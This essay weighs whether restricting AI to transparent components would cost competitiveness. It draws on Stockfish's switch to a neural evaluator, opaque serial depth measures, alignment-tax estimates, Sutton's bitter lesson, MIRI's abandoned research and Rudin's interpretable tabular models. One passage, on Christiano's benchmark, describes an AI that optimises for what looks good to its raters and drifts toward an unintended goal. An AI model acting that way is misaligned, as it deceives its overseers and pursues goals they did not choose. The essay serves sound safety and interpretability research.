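# Whether Restricting AI Systems to Those With Little Opaque Learning Would Cost Competitiveness

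## What it means to restrict opaque learning and to stay competitive

Most capable AI systems today rely on large neural networks, and nobody can tell by inspecting such a network how it reaches its answers. Some AI safety researchers propose building AI mainly from parts whose workings people can state and check, relying as little as possible on components that work for reasons nobody can follow. These systems may be weaker, more expensive or later to arrive than unrestricted ones. If so, few people will use them, and whatever safety they offer will protect very little. Researchers disagree about how large these disadvantages would be, partly because they measure different things.

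Computer chess is a small case in which people measured how much opaque learning improved a system. Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, searches through sequences of moves and replies, scores the position at the end of each, and picks the move that holds up best against the best defence. Until 2020, people wrote the rules that produced the score. *Chess*, a page of university course notes (Cafiero, 2026), prints part of that code, which a chess player can follow. The code adds up terms for the value of the pieces, the squares they stand on, the pawns, mobility, threats, space and the king, and takes the difference between the two sides. In August 2020, the project added a trained neural network as another way to score positions, using the same kind of search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in 60,000 test games between the two versions, the network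 version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest.

### What training does, and why its product is hard to read

A neural network of this kind is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters without anyone entering rules about open files or exposed kings. The formula turns a position into a score, and the training procedure compares that score with a target. A calculation called backpropagation then finds the small change to each parameter that would have brought the score closer to the target. The procedure makes those changes and repeats the process on millions more positions.

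The training targets came from the readable program. As cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) explains, the developers had the version with written rules search deeply from each position and used the outcome as the right answer. *Chess AI* (2021) calls the network a "search depth multiplier" because it predicts at once what the written rules yield only after searching several moves ahead.

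The trained network is easy to describe but hard to understand. For each king, the input has 41,024 possible entries, which record where that king stands and which other piece stands on which square. The first layer turns each king's entries into 256 numbers, using about 10.5 million parameters. Three much smaller layers, with about 17,500 parameters between them, turn the two sets of 256 into one score. Anyone can check any single multiplication, but the 256 numbers have no names. The old code had a line for mobility that a player could dispute. The network instead has, for example, the 137th of the 256 numbers, whose meaning, if it has one that a person would recognise, is spread over about 41,000 parameters that training adjusted to reduce an average error.

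Readability is a matter of degree, though. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined the network inside AlphaZero, a program that combines learning with search, for traces of human chess concepts, including the terms of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function.

*Opaque learning* means training that produces a working component whose internal reasoning people cannot read. A *transparent component* is one whose operation people can state and check, such as a search procedure, a rule list or a short program. Stockfish with its network combines both kinds of component, so it is a *hybrid system*. Learning does not by itself make a component opaque. Stockfish's handwritten evaluation also contained many numbers, which the developers tuned by playing test games, but people can still read a tuned weight on a familiar term such as "mobility".

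### Algorithm, content and behaviour

"Opaque" can describe the learning algorithm, the learned content or the behaviour of the whole system, and a claim about one may not hold for the others.

The algorithm is usually the clearest of the three. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes in a few sentences how Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program modeled on AlphaZero, is trained. The program plays against itself, using a search guided by its network, and training adjusts the network to predict how often the search visited each move and who won the game. This produces a large set of parameter values, the learned content, which people cannot read. So a developer who promises to use only simple and well-understood learning algorithms has promised nothing about what those algorithms produce. A short training recipe also isn't enough by itself to make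 a model interpretable under the definition in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026). That paper counts the training procedure as part of a model, but its definition depends on whether people can understand, or at least approximate, the model's inner workings and how it reaches its output.

A person can also read part of a network's content correctly and still predict its behaviour wrongly. Earlier work had found a look-ahead mechanism inside Leela's network, which represents future moves and uses those representations in choosing its next move. Sandmann and colleagues decoded the network's preferred move after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 chess puzzles in which a middle layer preferred the winning move but the final output was a different one, against 23,601 that the network solved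 under the same selection criteria. The look-ahead worked normally in the failures too, but a drift towards safer play in the late layers overrode it. When the researchers counteracted that drift, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. They tested the network mainly without the search that normally surrounds it, so the result concerns the learned part more than the full program. Still, anyone who had found the mechanism and concluded that the network plays the move it computes would have been wrong in all 8,648 positions.

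Readable content does not guarantee orderly behaviour either. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a test in which Stockfish scored pairs of positions that should get the same score, such as a board and a transformed copy of it. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the neural network version's two scores differed by more than 0.25 for 3.6% of the transformed boards, compared with 12.4% for the version with written rules and the same amount of search. The written-rules version also did worse on positions with forced moves, and the two versions did about equally well on the remaining two checks. The written-rules version became the more consistent of the two only when it got far more search. This is a limited test, because consistency is narrower than predictability, but it gives no support to the idea that legible rules alone make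 output orderly.

### How to measure "little" opaque learning

Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that learned models differ from classical scientific ones only in size. If so, the natural way to limit opaque learning would be to count *learned parameters*. The count is easy to get and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show what the parameters do in the system or how long a computation runs before a person can look at an intermediate result.

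One could instead ask what *share of decisions* the learned part makes. For a while after 2020, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), Stockfish used its network only for quiet positions and kept the quicker written rules for positions where grabbing pawns might be enough to win. Anyone could have logged which of the two scored each position. (The split gained the program another 20 Elo points, on the usual scale of playing strength, so for a time less opaque learning was also the stronger choice.)

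A newer measure is the amount of unreadable computation between readable steps. Language models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, on the way to an answer, and each piece of text becomes input for the next. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) treats that text as readable and measures how much step-by-step work can happen between one readable point and the next. It defines a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit of manageable size that computes the same function, where a circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Searching all such circuits is infeasible, so the paper calculates an upper bound from the network's own structure. A multiplication or a simple function of one number counts as one step. A sum of *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* steps, because the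 additions can run in parallel pairs.

For Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, the bound is 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, each at its maximum text length. The larger model has 27 times the parameters, but its depth bound is only about 2.6 times as high. This is because depth in a Transformer, the standard design for language models, grows roughly as L × (log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the length of the text and D the width of each layer. Widening the layers therefore adds many parameters but very little depth.

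The measure depends heavily on what counts as readable, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* uses a permissive definition. Text counts as readable if it comes from a model that was first trained to imitate material people can understand, even if later training has made the text hard to follow. Under this definition, a group of models exchanging written messages has no more opaque serial depth than one of them alone. A model that passes its internal states back to itself instead of text multiplies its depth by the number of passes.

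Redwood Research also rules out any readable step through which training sends corrections backwards, which leads to the last measure, the *extent of end-to-end training*. Training a system end to end means adjusting all its parts together to improve one final score. An intermediate result tuned to be useful to the next part can drift from the meaning people attach to it. A process-based system, at the opposite extreme, is built from steps that people understand, each judged on its own role and not on the final result. Counting how many of the connections between parts the training signal crosses gives a rough measure of how far a system is trained end to end.

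The same system can have a lot of opaque learning by one of these measures and little by another. Stockfish is an example when its 2020 network scores every position. By share of decisions, its judging of positions is wholly opaque, although people wrote the search. But the network has about a hundredth as many parameters as the smallest Gemma 3 model in the comparison. Its depth is also tiny, at about 40 steps by the counting rule of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, applied to the layer sizes that cp4space lists. Training adjusted only the network, not the search. A regulation that capped depth would allow this program, while one that capped the learned share of judgements would forbid it. Anyone who proposes "little opaque learning" therefore has to specify which quantity should be little before the effect on competitiveness can be estimated.

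### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

*Competitiveness* is how close a restricted system comes to the best unrestricted one in performance, cost and date of arrival. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, found the notion murky and split it in two. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could produce the system in the proposed way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

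A proposal can fail on either training competitiveness or performance competitiveness alone. In one scheme that Hubinger examines, a person inspects the model during training with the help of an earlier version of it. If training does not naturally yield models transparent enough to pass the inspection, the scheme fails on training competitiveness, no matter how well a model that passed would perform. Performance competitiveness depends on the job. Stockfish with written rules instead of a learned network would still be good enough for analysing a club player's games, but not for the engine championships. The Stockfish project reports that its current program, whose network learned from hundreds of billions of positions, consistently takes first place in those championships.

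The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost performance that developers accept to make a system safer. Nobody kept written rules in Stockfish for safety, so chess illustrates how to measure such a tax but is little evidence of its size elsewhere. The tax is measured in three units.

The simplest measure is *lost score at equal compute*. On the Elo scale, the rating gap between two players predicts their expected score. In the August 2020 test, with equal thinking time on one processor thread, the written rules were about 93 points behind the network, which means they took roughly 37% of the available points. A January 2024 text from the project's wiki, copied into the Lichess forum thread *SF wiki exploration*, puts the written rules about 250 points behind, or an expected score near 19%, but gives no test conditions. Developers kept improving the network, so a gap measured in one year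 can be badly out of date three years later.

The *compute multiple* is how many times more computation the restricted system needs to reach the same score. It is undefined if no amount of extra computation closes the gap. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* matched two settings of Stockfish 15.1 against the same opponent, Leela with a fixed amount of search, in at least 1,000 games per setting. With its neural network, Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per search to draw level. With written rules, it needed about 4,100,000, some 50 times as many. But the written rules score a position about twice as fast, so the multiple in time is nearer 25. The paper also gives 1,400,000 elsewhere for what seems to be the same quantity, which would make the multiple in positions about 17. Even so, a moderate gap in rating points can correspond to a very large gap in computation.

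*Delay* is how much later the restricted system reaches a given level than the unrestricted one did. Converting a compute multiple into a delay requires further assumptions about how fast developers gain computing power. Chess doesn't provide a clear figure for delay because the Stockfish project deleted its written evaluation rules in August 2023, before they could catch up with neural networks. The project announced version 16.1 as its first release to rely on neural networks alone for evaluation.

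There are three views on how much competitiveness AI in general would lose under the restriction. The first is that it would lose too much, because the abilities that make modern systems valuable come from the learning that would be limited. The second is that transparent models can match opaque ones, at least on many of the tasks that matter, if people put in the work to build them. The third is that some opaque learning is indispensable but should be confined to parts of a system whose overall structure people can still follow.

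## The view that the restriction would cost too much

People who expect the restriction to make AI systems uncompetitive argue that few people will use a safer system unless it performs nearly as well as the best unsafe one, and that the best systems get their abilities from large opaque networks. They add that researchers have tried for decades to get the same abilities from parts they understand, and have mostly lost to methods that require less understanding. Several people who make this argument work on AI safety, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the loss of competitiveness.

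### Why a safe system has to be nearly as good

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI when he made this argument in 2018, describes an AI that developers could build from known techniques without worrying about safety, and asks whether a safe version could do nearly as well. One of his benchmarks has three learned parts. The first chooses actions much as AlphaZero chooses moves, with networks that guide a tree search and then learn to predict its results. The second predicts what the system will observe after a series of actions. The third predicts how highly people would rate that series. Christiano thinks such a system could plausibly outcompete humans by a wide margin if its networks were very powerful. He also thinks it would be dangerous, because it would search for outcomes that seem good to the people rating them, and its learned value function might steer the search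 towards a goal nobody intended.

The further a safe system falls short of the benchmark, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on safety and accept the risk. Christiano's reason is that faster technological progress tends to bring a larger share of the world's resources, so anyone who goes slowly while others go fast risks losing out. He guessed that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without this rivalry, because most people would still want the benefits of AI as soon as they could have them. He also expects the first developers of very capable AI to have little time for a slower method, because the world will already be full of AI that is almost as good.

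This premise sets a standard without quantifying it. Nobody knows whether a system that costs 10% more to run, or twice as much, would survive the competition. Some safety researchers have argued that a safe system doesn't have to match the benchmark at everything. Developers could build the least powerful system able to stabilise the situation, then use the time gained to work out what to do next. That system could be less capable than its unsafe rivals, but it would still have to arrive before them. The other obvious reply is coordination, since an agreement that binds everyone would also remove the rivals.

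### Plans that nobody can follow

Christiano also argues that people who always reject AI proposals they don't understand would permanently give up a large range of things AI could do for them. Suppose an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physical argument that no physicist can follow. The operators can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. Christiano expects the problem to grow as a system becomes more capable, because its overseers will be unable to understand the reasons for many of its individual actions and can then judge only whether the results look good.

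The argument is strong against a rule that people must understand every decision, which is close to what a process-based system requires. It is weaker against a limit on opaque components. Stockfish with its old written rules had no opaque parts, yet it could examine millions of positions before choosing a move, more than any player could follow. Conversely, an opaque network could propose a bridge that engineers can check with ordinary calculations, so people can gain confidence in a proposal without understanding how it came about. For the accelerator, physicists could test a single magnet or build a small version first. Where a test is itself irreversible, they would have to either trust the proposal or refuse it, as Christiano says. He does not estimate how much of the value lies in such cases, and people could later accept some of what they refuse today, once they had learned the physics.

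A more general argument appears in the discussion of Christiano (2017), *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Christiano proposes keeping powerful learning but changing what it learns from. Just as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learns to predict the results of its own search, a safe assistant could learn to predict what it would conclude if it thought for longer. One reader objected that learning restricted to methods people can trust would very probably do much worse than unrestricted learning. Another reader argued that, as a matter of logic, someone who optimises for efficiency alone will end up with more of it than someone who optimises for both efficiency and safety.

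The first reader also gave odds on how much longer it would take to build a safe general AI with a narrow form of Christiano's method than to build one while ignoring safety. The reader assumed that OpenAI could do the latter in some number of years with $10 million a year.

| Time needed, as a multiple of the unsafe system's | Reader's probability that the safe one takes no longer |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3% |
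| 2 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

On these odds, the safe version would probably take more than ten times as long, with a 40% chance of taking more than a hundred times as long or never arriving. But these are one reader's guesses, and that reader knew of no strong evidence either way. The odds also concern a restriction to learning that people can trust to be safe, which is different from a restriction to little opaque learning.

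If every permitted design is also open to unrestricted developers, the best permitted design can't beat the best design overall. But in practice developers settle for the best design they can find in the time they have, and a restriction may help them find a better one by making mistakes easier to spot. For a time, the chess engine Stockfish was stronger when it used its neural network less often.

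### The bitter lesson

The historical part of the case comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who treat computing power as fixed have few ways to improve a system except to build in human knowledge. This helps at first, but in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that keep it from using the extra computation. Progress levels off, and a method that scales better overtakes the system.

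Sutton rests this on four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, when search at scale, combined with a value function learned from self-play, made earlier work on human Go knowledge irrelevant.
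- **Speech recognition.** In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Statistical methods built on hidden Markov models, which treat sounds as the product of a chain of unseen states, beat them. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and did better still.
- **Computer vision.** Researchers once built programs to look for edges, cylinders or hand-designed features. Deep networks dropped all of these and kept only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few related assumptions.

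Sutton's argument does not favor opacity as such. He names two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and people can read a search procedure. By his own account, learning played no big role in his first example, the 1997 chess program, so a transparent method beat human expertise there. In all four of his cases, the losing methods relied on knowledge of the subject that researchers had put in by hand, but people could read the winning method in some cases and not in others.

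The later cases give more reason to think that limiting opaque learning would make systems less competitive. In Go, vision and modern speech recognition, much of the improvement came from learned networks. A 2020 match between two versions of Stockfish is a cleaner test than any of Sutton's cases, because the versions differed only in how they scored positions, and the one that used a network won. Sutton also gives a reason to expect this pattern to continue. He holds that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, because the world is, and that developers should build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. If he is right, a competitive system has to contain an enormous amount that nobody wrote down, and anyone who wants to read it has to deal with all of that complexity at once.

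However, a very complicated system can still be readable. No one understands all the code of a large operating system, but engineers can look up any part and find out what it does. Chris Olah, who led work at OpenAI on understanding the insides of neural networks, has suggested that people could in principle translate a network into code of that kind, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. This is a hope about what careful study could achieve, and it would fully answer Sutton only if it came true for the most capable systems.

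If Sutton is right, the alignment tax also grows over time. A restricted system that depends on human-written content would be fairly competitive at first and fall further behind as computation got cheaper. The widening gap between Stockfish's written rules and its network fits this, but the developers were working on the network in those years, so the gap could reflect either a limit on written rules or neglect of them. Sutton acknowledges that working on one approach takes time away from the other.

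His essay also picks the most prominent examples of his lesson and doesn't count the cases where built-in knowledge remained useful. He doesn't say how much worse the losing methods were or how long they stayed competitive, so his history suggests that the restriction would reduce competitiveness, but not by how much. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) agrees that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems this is true of. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, which makes it easy to use computation to improve at them, while a system that gives legal or political advice has no such measure of success.

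### Messy and principled AI

Sutton says that nobody should try to write down the contents of a mind. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, disagreed with Christiano for years over a similar question. The question was whether to make "messy" AI safe, meaning AI produced by training or some other blind search, or to develop "principled" AI from a theory of good reasoning, much as engineers work from physics.

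MIRI's researchers started from the intuition that something can look messy only because nobody has found the simple principle behind it. A person confused about free will can ask what kind of reasoning procedure would produce that confusion, and often the confusion goes away. Developers can train a network without gaining this kind of understanding. If a network learns to guess which mathematical statements are true, its developers still don't know how to reason well about mathematics they haven't proved. MIRI's researchers wanted more procedures like minimax, the rule Stockfish's search uses to pick a move. A person could arrive at minimax by watching their own thinking during a game, so when a program follows it, people can see why the program does what it does. The researchers also thought that simple rules of reasoning would work on questions where nobody can check the answer, just as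 scientists make predictions about galaxies they will never visit.

As people at MIRI understood him, Christiano thought that good reasoning may be more like biology, with a few large principles and a mass of detail that no simple rule captures. AI researchers have often tried to work out how people do something and then formalise it, but this has not reliably produced the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggests that systems acquire better rules of reasoning by learning them than by having people write them. His other reason was that safety researchers are a small part of the AI field, so they shouldn't expect to discover a better foundation for AI than everyone else has. He wanted them to take whatever technique works best and look for a safe version that works for the same reason.

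The two positions partly overlapped, since Christiano mostly agreed that simple rules of reasoning can carry over to new questions. MIRI's approach had the advantage of needing only one good design, while Christiano's had to work with whichever technique proved most competitive. Still, what had worked so far favored Christiano's position, although the success of a hybrid such as Stockfish is not purely evidence for messy methods.

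Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, was more pessimistic than either side. He thought a safe system would be more complex than an unsafe one, and that complexity costs money in design, coding, maintenance and security. For example, a system that has to keep consulting a human controller gives attackers an extra target. He expected safe and competitive AI to take far more time and resources for many untidy reasons, though he didn't expect anyone to prove it impossible. He therefore wanted other approaches that don't depend on competing on efficiency. His argument applies to the mechanisms that make a system follow human values. Transparent parts could offset some of these costs, since engineers find faults more quickly in code they can read, but nobody in the exchange estimated the size of either effect.

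### Design against search

Safety researchers also describe the choice as one between search and design. Training is a search in the broad sense of finding parameters that score well, whether or not anyone knows why they work. Designers build a thing together with an account of why it should work. To make chopsticks by search, a factory would have one department turn out random shapes and another send back only a mark for each pair. Nobody makes chopsticks, aeroplanes or microwave ovens this way, so machine learning looks unusual compared with the rest of engineering.

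Christiano accepts that design has worked elsewhere, but says that search is far ahead of it in AI and that there is no record of competitive designs to extrapolate from. He is more hopeful about the longer run, because AI systems may become the designers, and design would then benefit from cheap computation too. The gap between designed and learned systems also depends on which part people design. AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of each game. Its successor, MuZero, learned a model of each game instead and performed only somewhat better. Learning therefore added little when it replaced rules supplied by people, but a great deal when it replaced the human-designed scoring of positions in Stockfish.

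In 2019 Olah said that designing models from principles would need a lot of progress before it could seriously compete with mainstream machine learning, including automated searches for better network structures. One of his examples came from his team's work on InceptionV1, a network that recognises images. The team found a cluster of artificial neurons in one place that responded to three-dimensional curves, which gave them a good idea of where to add neurons if they wanted the network to handle such shapes better. But while they studied the network, other researchers added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

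People had asked Olah whether his research on understanding models might speed up dangerous AI, and he took the size of the gap as a reason not to worry much about that yet. He also pointed out that researchers learn little from most machine learning experiments beyond whether a score went up or down, and could learn far more by looking inside the network. That advantage might one day outweigh the speed of trial and error.

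More recent writers still disagree about whether the restriction would reduce competitiveness. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that the fastest path to more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work. Yet it also warns that a real science of AI would probably make AI more powerful long before it made AI safe. If both claims are right, understanding is slow to acquire but does not hold back those who have it. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* is more optimistic, observing that progress in most technologies has gone together with scientific understanding. Goodfire, a company that works on interpreting models, has an interest in this conclusion. It also says that AI is advancing at a staggering pace while understanding is not, which is what the pessimists would expect.

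### MIRI's search for new foundations

MIRI made the most direct attempt to build the principled alternative. In 2017 it began research that MIRI (2018) describes as a search for entirely new foundations for optimization, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". The new methods were meant to replace gradient descent, which trains today's networks through repeated small corrections, and to be as widely applicable. The researchers also hoped to find parts of thinking that people could clearly recognize as thinking, without going back to the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI. They built software to test their ideas.

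MIRI's aim was to become less confused about how to build safe AI. It said at the outset that it was not trying to beat modern machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. It expected most outsiders to see the work as academic, and admitted that its new algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon. So even complete success would not, by itself, have produced a system that met Christiano's standard.

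The research didn't meet its own goals either. In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later its director, Nate Soares, said the project had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020), meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. They stopped partly because progress was too slow given how soon they thought very powerful AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others kept trying to rescue the work. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

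It is hard to learn much about competitiveness from this. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in total in 2020, so this was a small group looking for an alternative to a method that a whole industry was improving. It kept the technical details private, so outsiders can't judge which of Soares's three explanations is right. A participant in the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* had already written that when a safety approach makes little progress, nobody can easily tell whether safe and competitive AI is too hard, the approach is wrong, the researchers aren't good enough, or they have started too early.

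The failure is better evidence that the restriction would cause delay. MIRI's researchers believed in the approach more than almost anyone, and after about three years they judged that it would not be ready in time. This should lower confidence that a transparent replacement for gradient descent will arrive soon. But MIRI was attempting the most ambitious way of meeting the restriction, which was to build a new foundation for AI as a whole. Its failure tells us little about whether people can build a readable model for one well-defined task, such as predicting from a table of medical records which patients will fall ill.

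## The view that transparent models can match opaque ones

The best evidence for transparent models comes from tasks like predicting illness from a table of records. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that people assume, without checking, that transparent models are less accurate on such tasks. Her claim covers a narrower range of tasks than Christiano and Sutton had in mind, so both sides could be right about the cases they know best.

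### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for people to follow how they reach each output. The common alternative is to train an opaque model and then build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that the explanation can't be fully faithful to the opaque model, because if it were, it could replace that model. An explanation that matches the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten.

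Rudin's main claim is that transparent models are often as accurate as opaque ones, provided that the data are structured and the features meaningful, as in a table whose columns stand for things like a person's age or number of previous arrests. On such data, she says, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) or a short list of rules. She reported that she had worked on many applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box.

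Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. She compares it with a model that consists of only three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, they predict no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases.

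The example is weaker evidence about opaque learning than it seems. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS, and its documentation suggests that people could follow it if the company published it. COMPAS is hard to inspect because it is secret, and matching it with three rules doesn't show that three rules can match a large trained model. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

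Her work on New York's power grid is closer to a real test. Her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from messy records, some of them from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A rival could have trained an opaque model on the corrected data too, so the developer of a readable model would find this advantage hard to keep, though someone still has to build the readable model first.

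Rudin also thinks that many older comparisons were unfair to readable models. CART, a method from 1984, grows a decision tree by choosing one good split at a time, and such methods may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Newer programs look for the best tree or rule list outright. CORELS, which produced the three rules on reoffending, minimises this quantity:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

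If λ is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. The analyst who sets λ therefore chooses how much accuracy to give up for a shorter model. Checking every possible list could take impractically long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to discard most of them without checking them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes the same complaint about Breiman, the statistician behind the decision-tree program CART. Breiman concluded in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex, but in her view he judged all decision trees by the ones CART could find. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model. Competitive interpretable models may therefore be scarce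 partly because most people don't try to build them.

### Why a simple and accurate model may exist

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes. Rudin used this effect to argue against Breiman.

To make this exact, take a class of models F, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and a loss L, which measures a model's average error on the training data. The *Rashomon set* contains every model in the class whose loss is within ε of the best one:

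R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best model in F) + ε }

The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) uses a small example to explain why the ratio matters. Suppose a complex class contains 100,000 models and 1% of them are good. Before seeing any data, someone draws 526 of the models at random and calls these the simple class. Each draw has about a 99% chance of producing a bad model, so the chance that all 526 are bad is roughly 0.99^526, or half a percent. The simple class is therefore almost certain to contain a good model, even though it is 190 times smaller. For the same probability, the simple class would need 5,156 models if only 0.1% of the complex class were good, and 104 if 5% were good.

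Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody chooses simple models at random, so for realistic classes they need two other conditions. Every complex model must have a simple one close to it, as a curve with many small wiggles has a smoother curve running near it. The loss must also be smooth, so that models with similar predictions have similar losses. The Rashomon set is a region in the space of all models. If it contains a ball whose radius is the greatest distance from any complex model to its nearest simple one, the simple model nearest the ball's centre must also lie in the set, which makes it nearly as accurate as the best model. If several such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains several simple models.

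This shows that a simple model exists, but finding the best sparse model can be extremely hard. "Simple" also has a technical meaning here, so a lower-degree polynomial counts as simpler even if a doctor finds it no easier to follow. Analysts also can't measure the set that matters most, the models that do well on the whole population, because they only have a sample.

According to Semenova and colleagues, if several standard algorithms that work in different ways reach about the same accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and searching it for a readable model is worth the effort. In all 52 public datasets they examined, allowing more complex models lowered the best achievable training error at first. After that, the error stayed roughly level while the share of good models shrank.

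### What the argument assumes about noise

The case depends on the Rashomon set being large, and Rudin traces its size to noise. Data are noisy in her sense when the same inputs can lead to different outcomes, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. No model of such data can be close to perfect, and a complicated one fits accidents in the training data and does worse on new cases. When analysts see this, they switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about the features and the leaves, this share is larger for shallower decision trees.

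The reasoning doesn't apply where the input determines the answer, as a photograph determines whether it shows a chair. Rudin accepts that "unimaginably complex" neural networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise. Chess also lacks noise, because with perfect play every position is won, lost or drawn, regardless of chance. Her theory therefore gives no reason to expect that a short formula can score positions accurately, so the defeat of Stockfish's written rules by a network isn't evidence against it.

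These problems differ in their inputs as well as their noise. People chose the columns of a medical table because they thought each one mattered, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing. Photographs combine clean answers with raw inputs, so they can't show which of the two makes large networks necessary. Chess suggests that clean answers may be enough, since the location of a king is meaningful and the network still won.

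### Measured gaps on tables

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports the broadest of the recent comparisons, covering 24 real datasets on subjects such as credit, marketing and health, and 16 artificial ones. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Krishnamoorthy tuned every model on data separate from the test cases.

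LightGBM and XGBoost, the opaque competitors, add up the outputs of many small decision trees. An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) adds up one learned curve per column and one table per selected pair of columns. RuleFit extracts if-then rules from trees. Krishnamoorthy's own method, IAIML, looks for pairs of columns that are informative together even if neither is informative alone, and caps the number of parts in the final model. One version adds new columns computed from those pairs, and the other only lets the paired columns into its search for patterns.

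| Model | Mean AUC, 24 real datasets | Mean number of parts to inspect, same datasets | Mean tuning time, all 40 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 | 8.0 s |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 | 21.1 s |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 | 7.8 s |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 | 126.4 s |
| IAIML, pattern search | 0.9002 | 140 | 7.3 s |
| IAIML, added columns | 0.8980 | 134 | 16.6 s |

The size of the gap depends on how readable the model needs to be. EBM scored 0.14 points below LightGBM (counting an AUC of 1 as 100 points) and level with XGBoost. Anyone can plot its curves and see how the predicted risk changes with age, but its curves and tables contain over 2,000 values. Reducing these to about 140 parts lowered the score by roughly another 0.8 points. That is still far more than three rules, or the roughly seven things that Rudin says people can hold in mind at once.

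On the artificial datasets, IAIML's score depended heavily on the designer's choice of parts. In one dataset, the answer depended on two pairs of columns among 100, and the added-columns version of IAIML scored 0.960 against 0.881 for XGBoost. In another, built on modular arithmetic, the same version scored only 0.710 because none of its ways of combining two columns fitted the pattern, while the pattern-search version scored 0.997. A developer who knows little about the problem could easily pick the wrong version.

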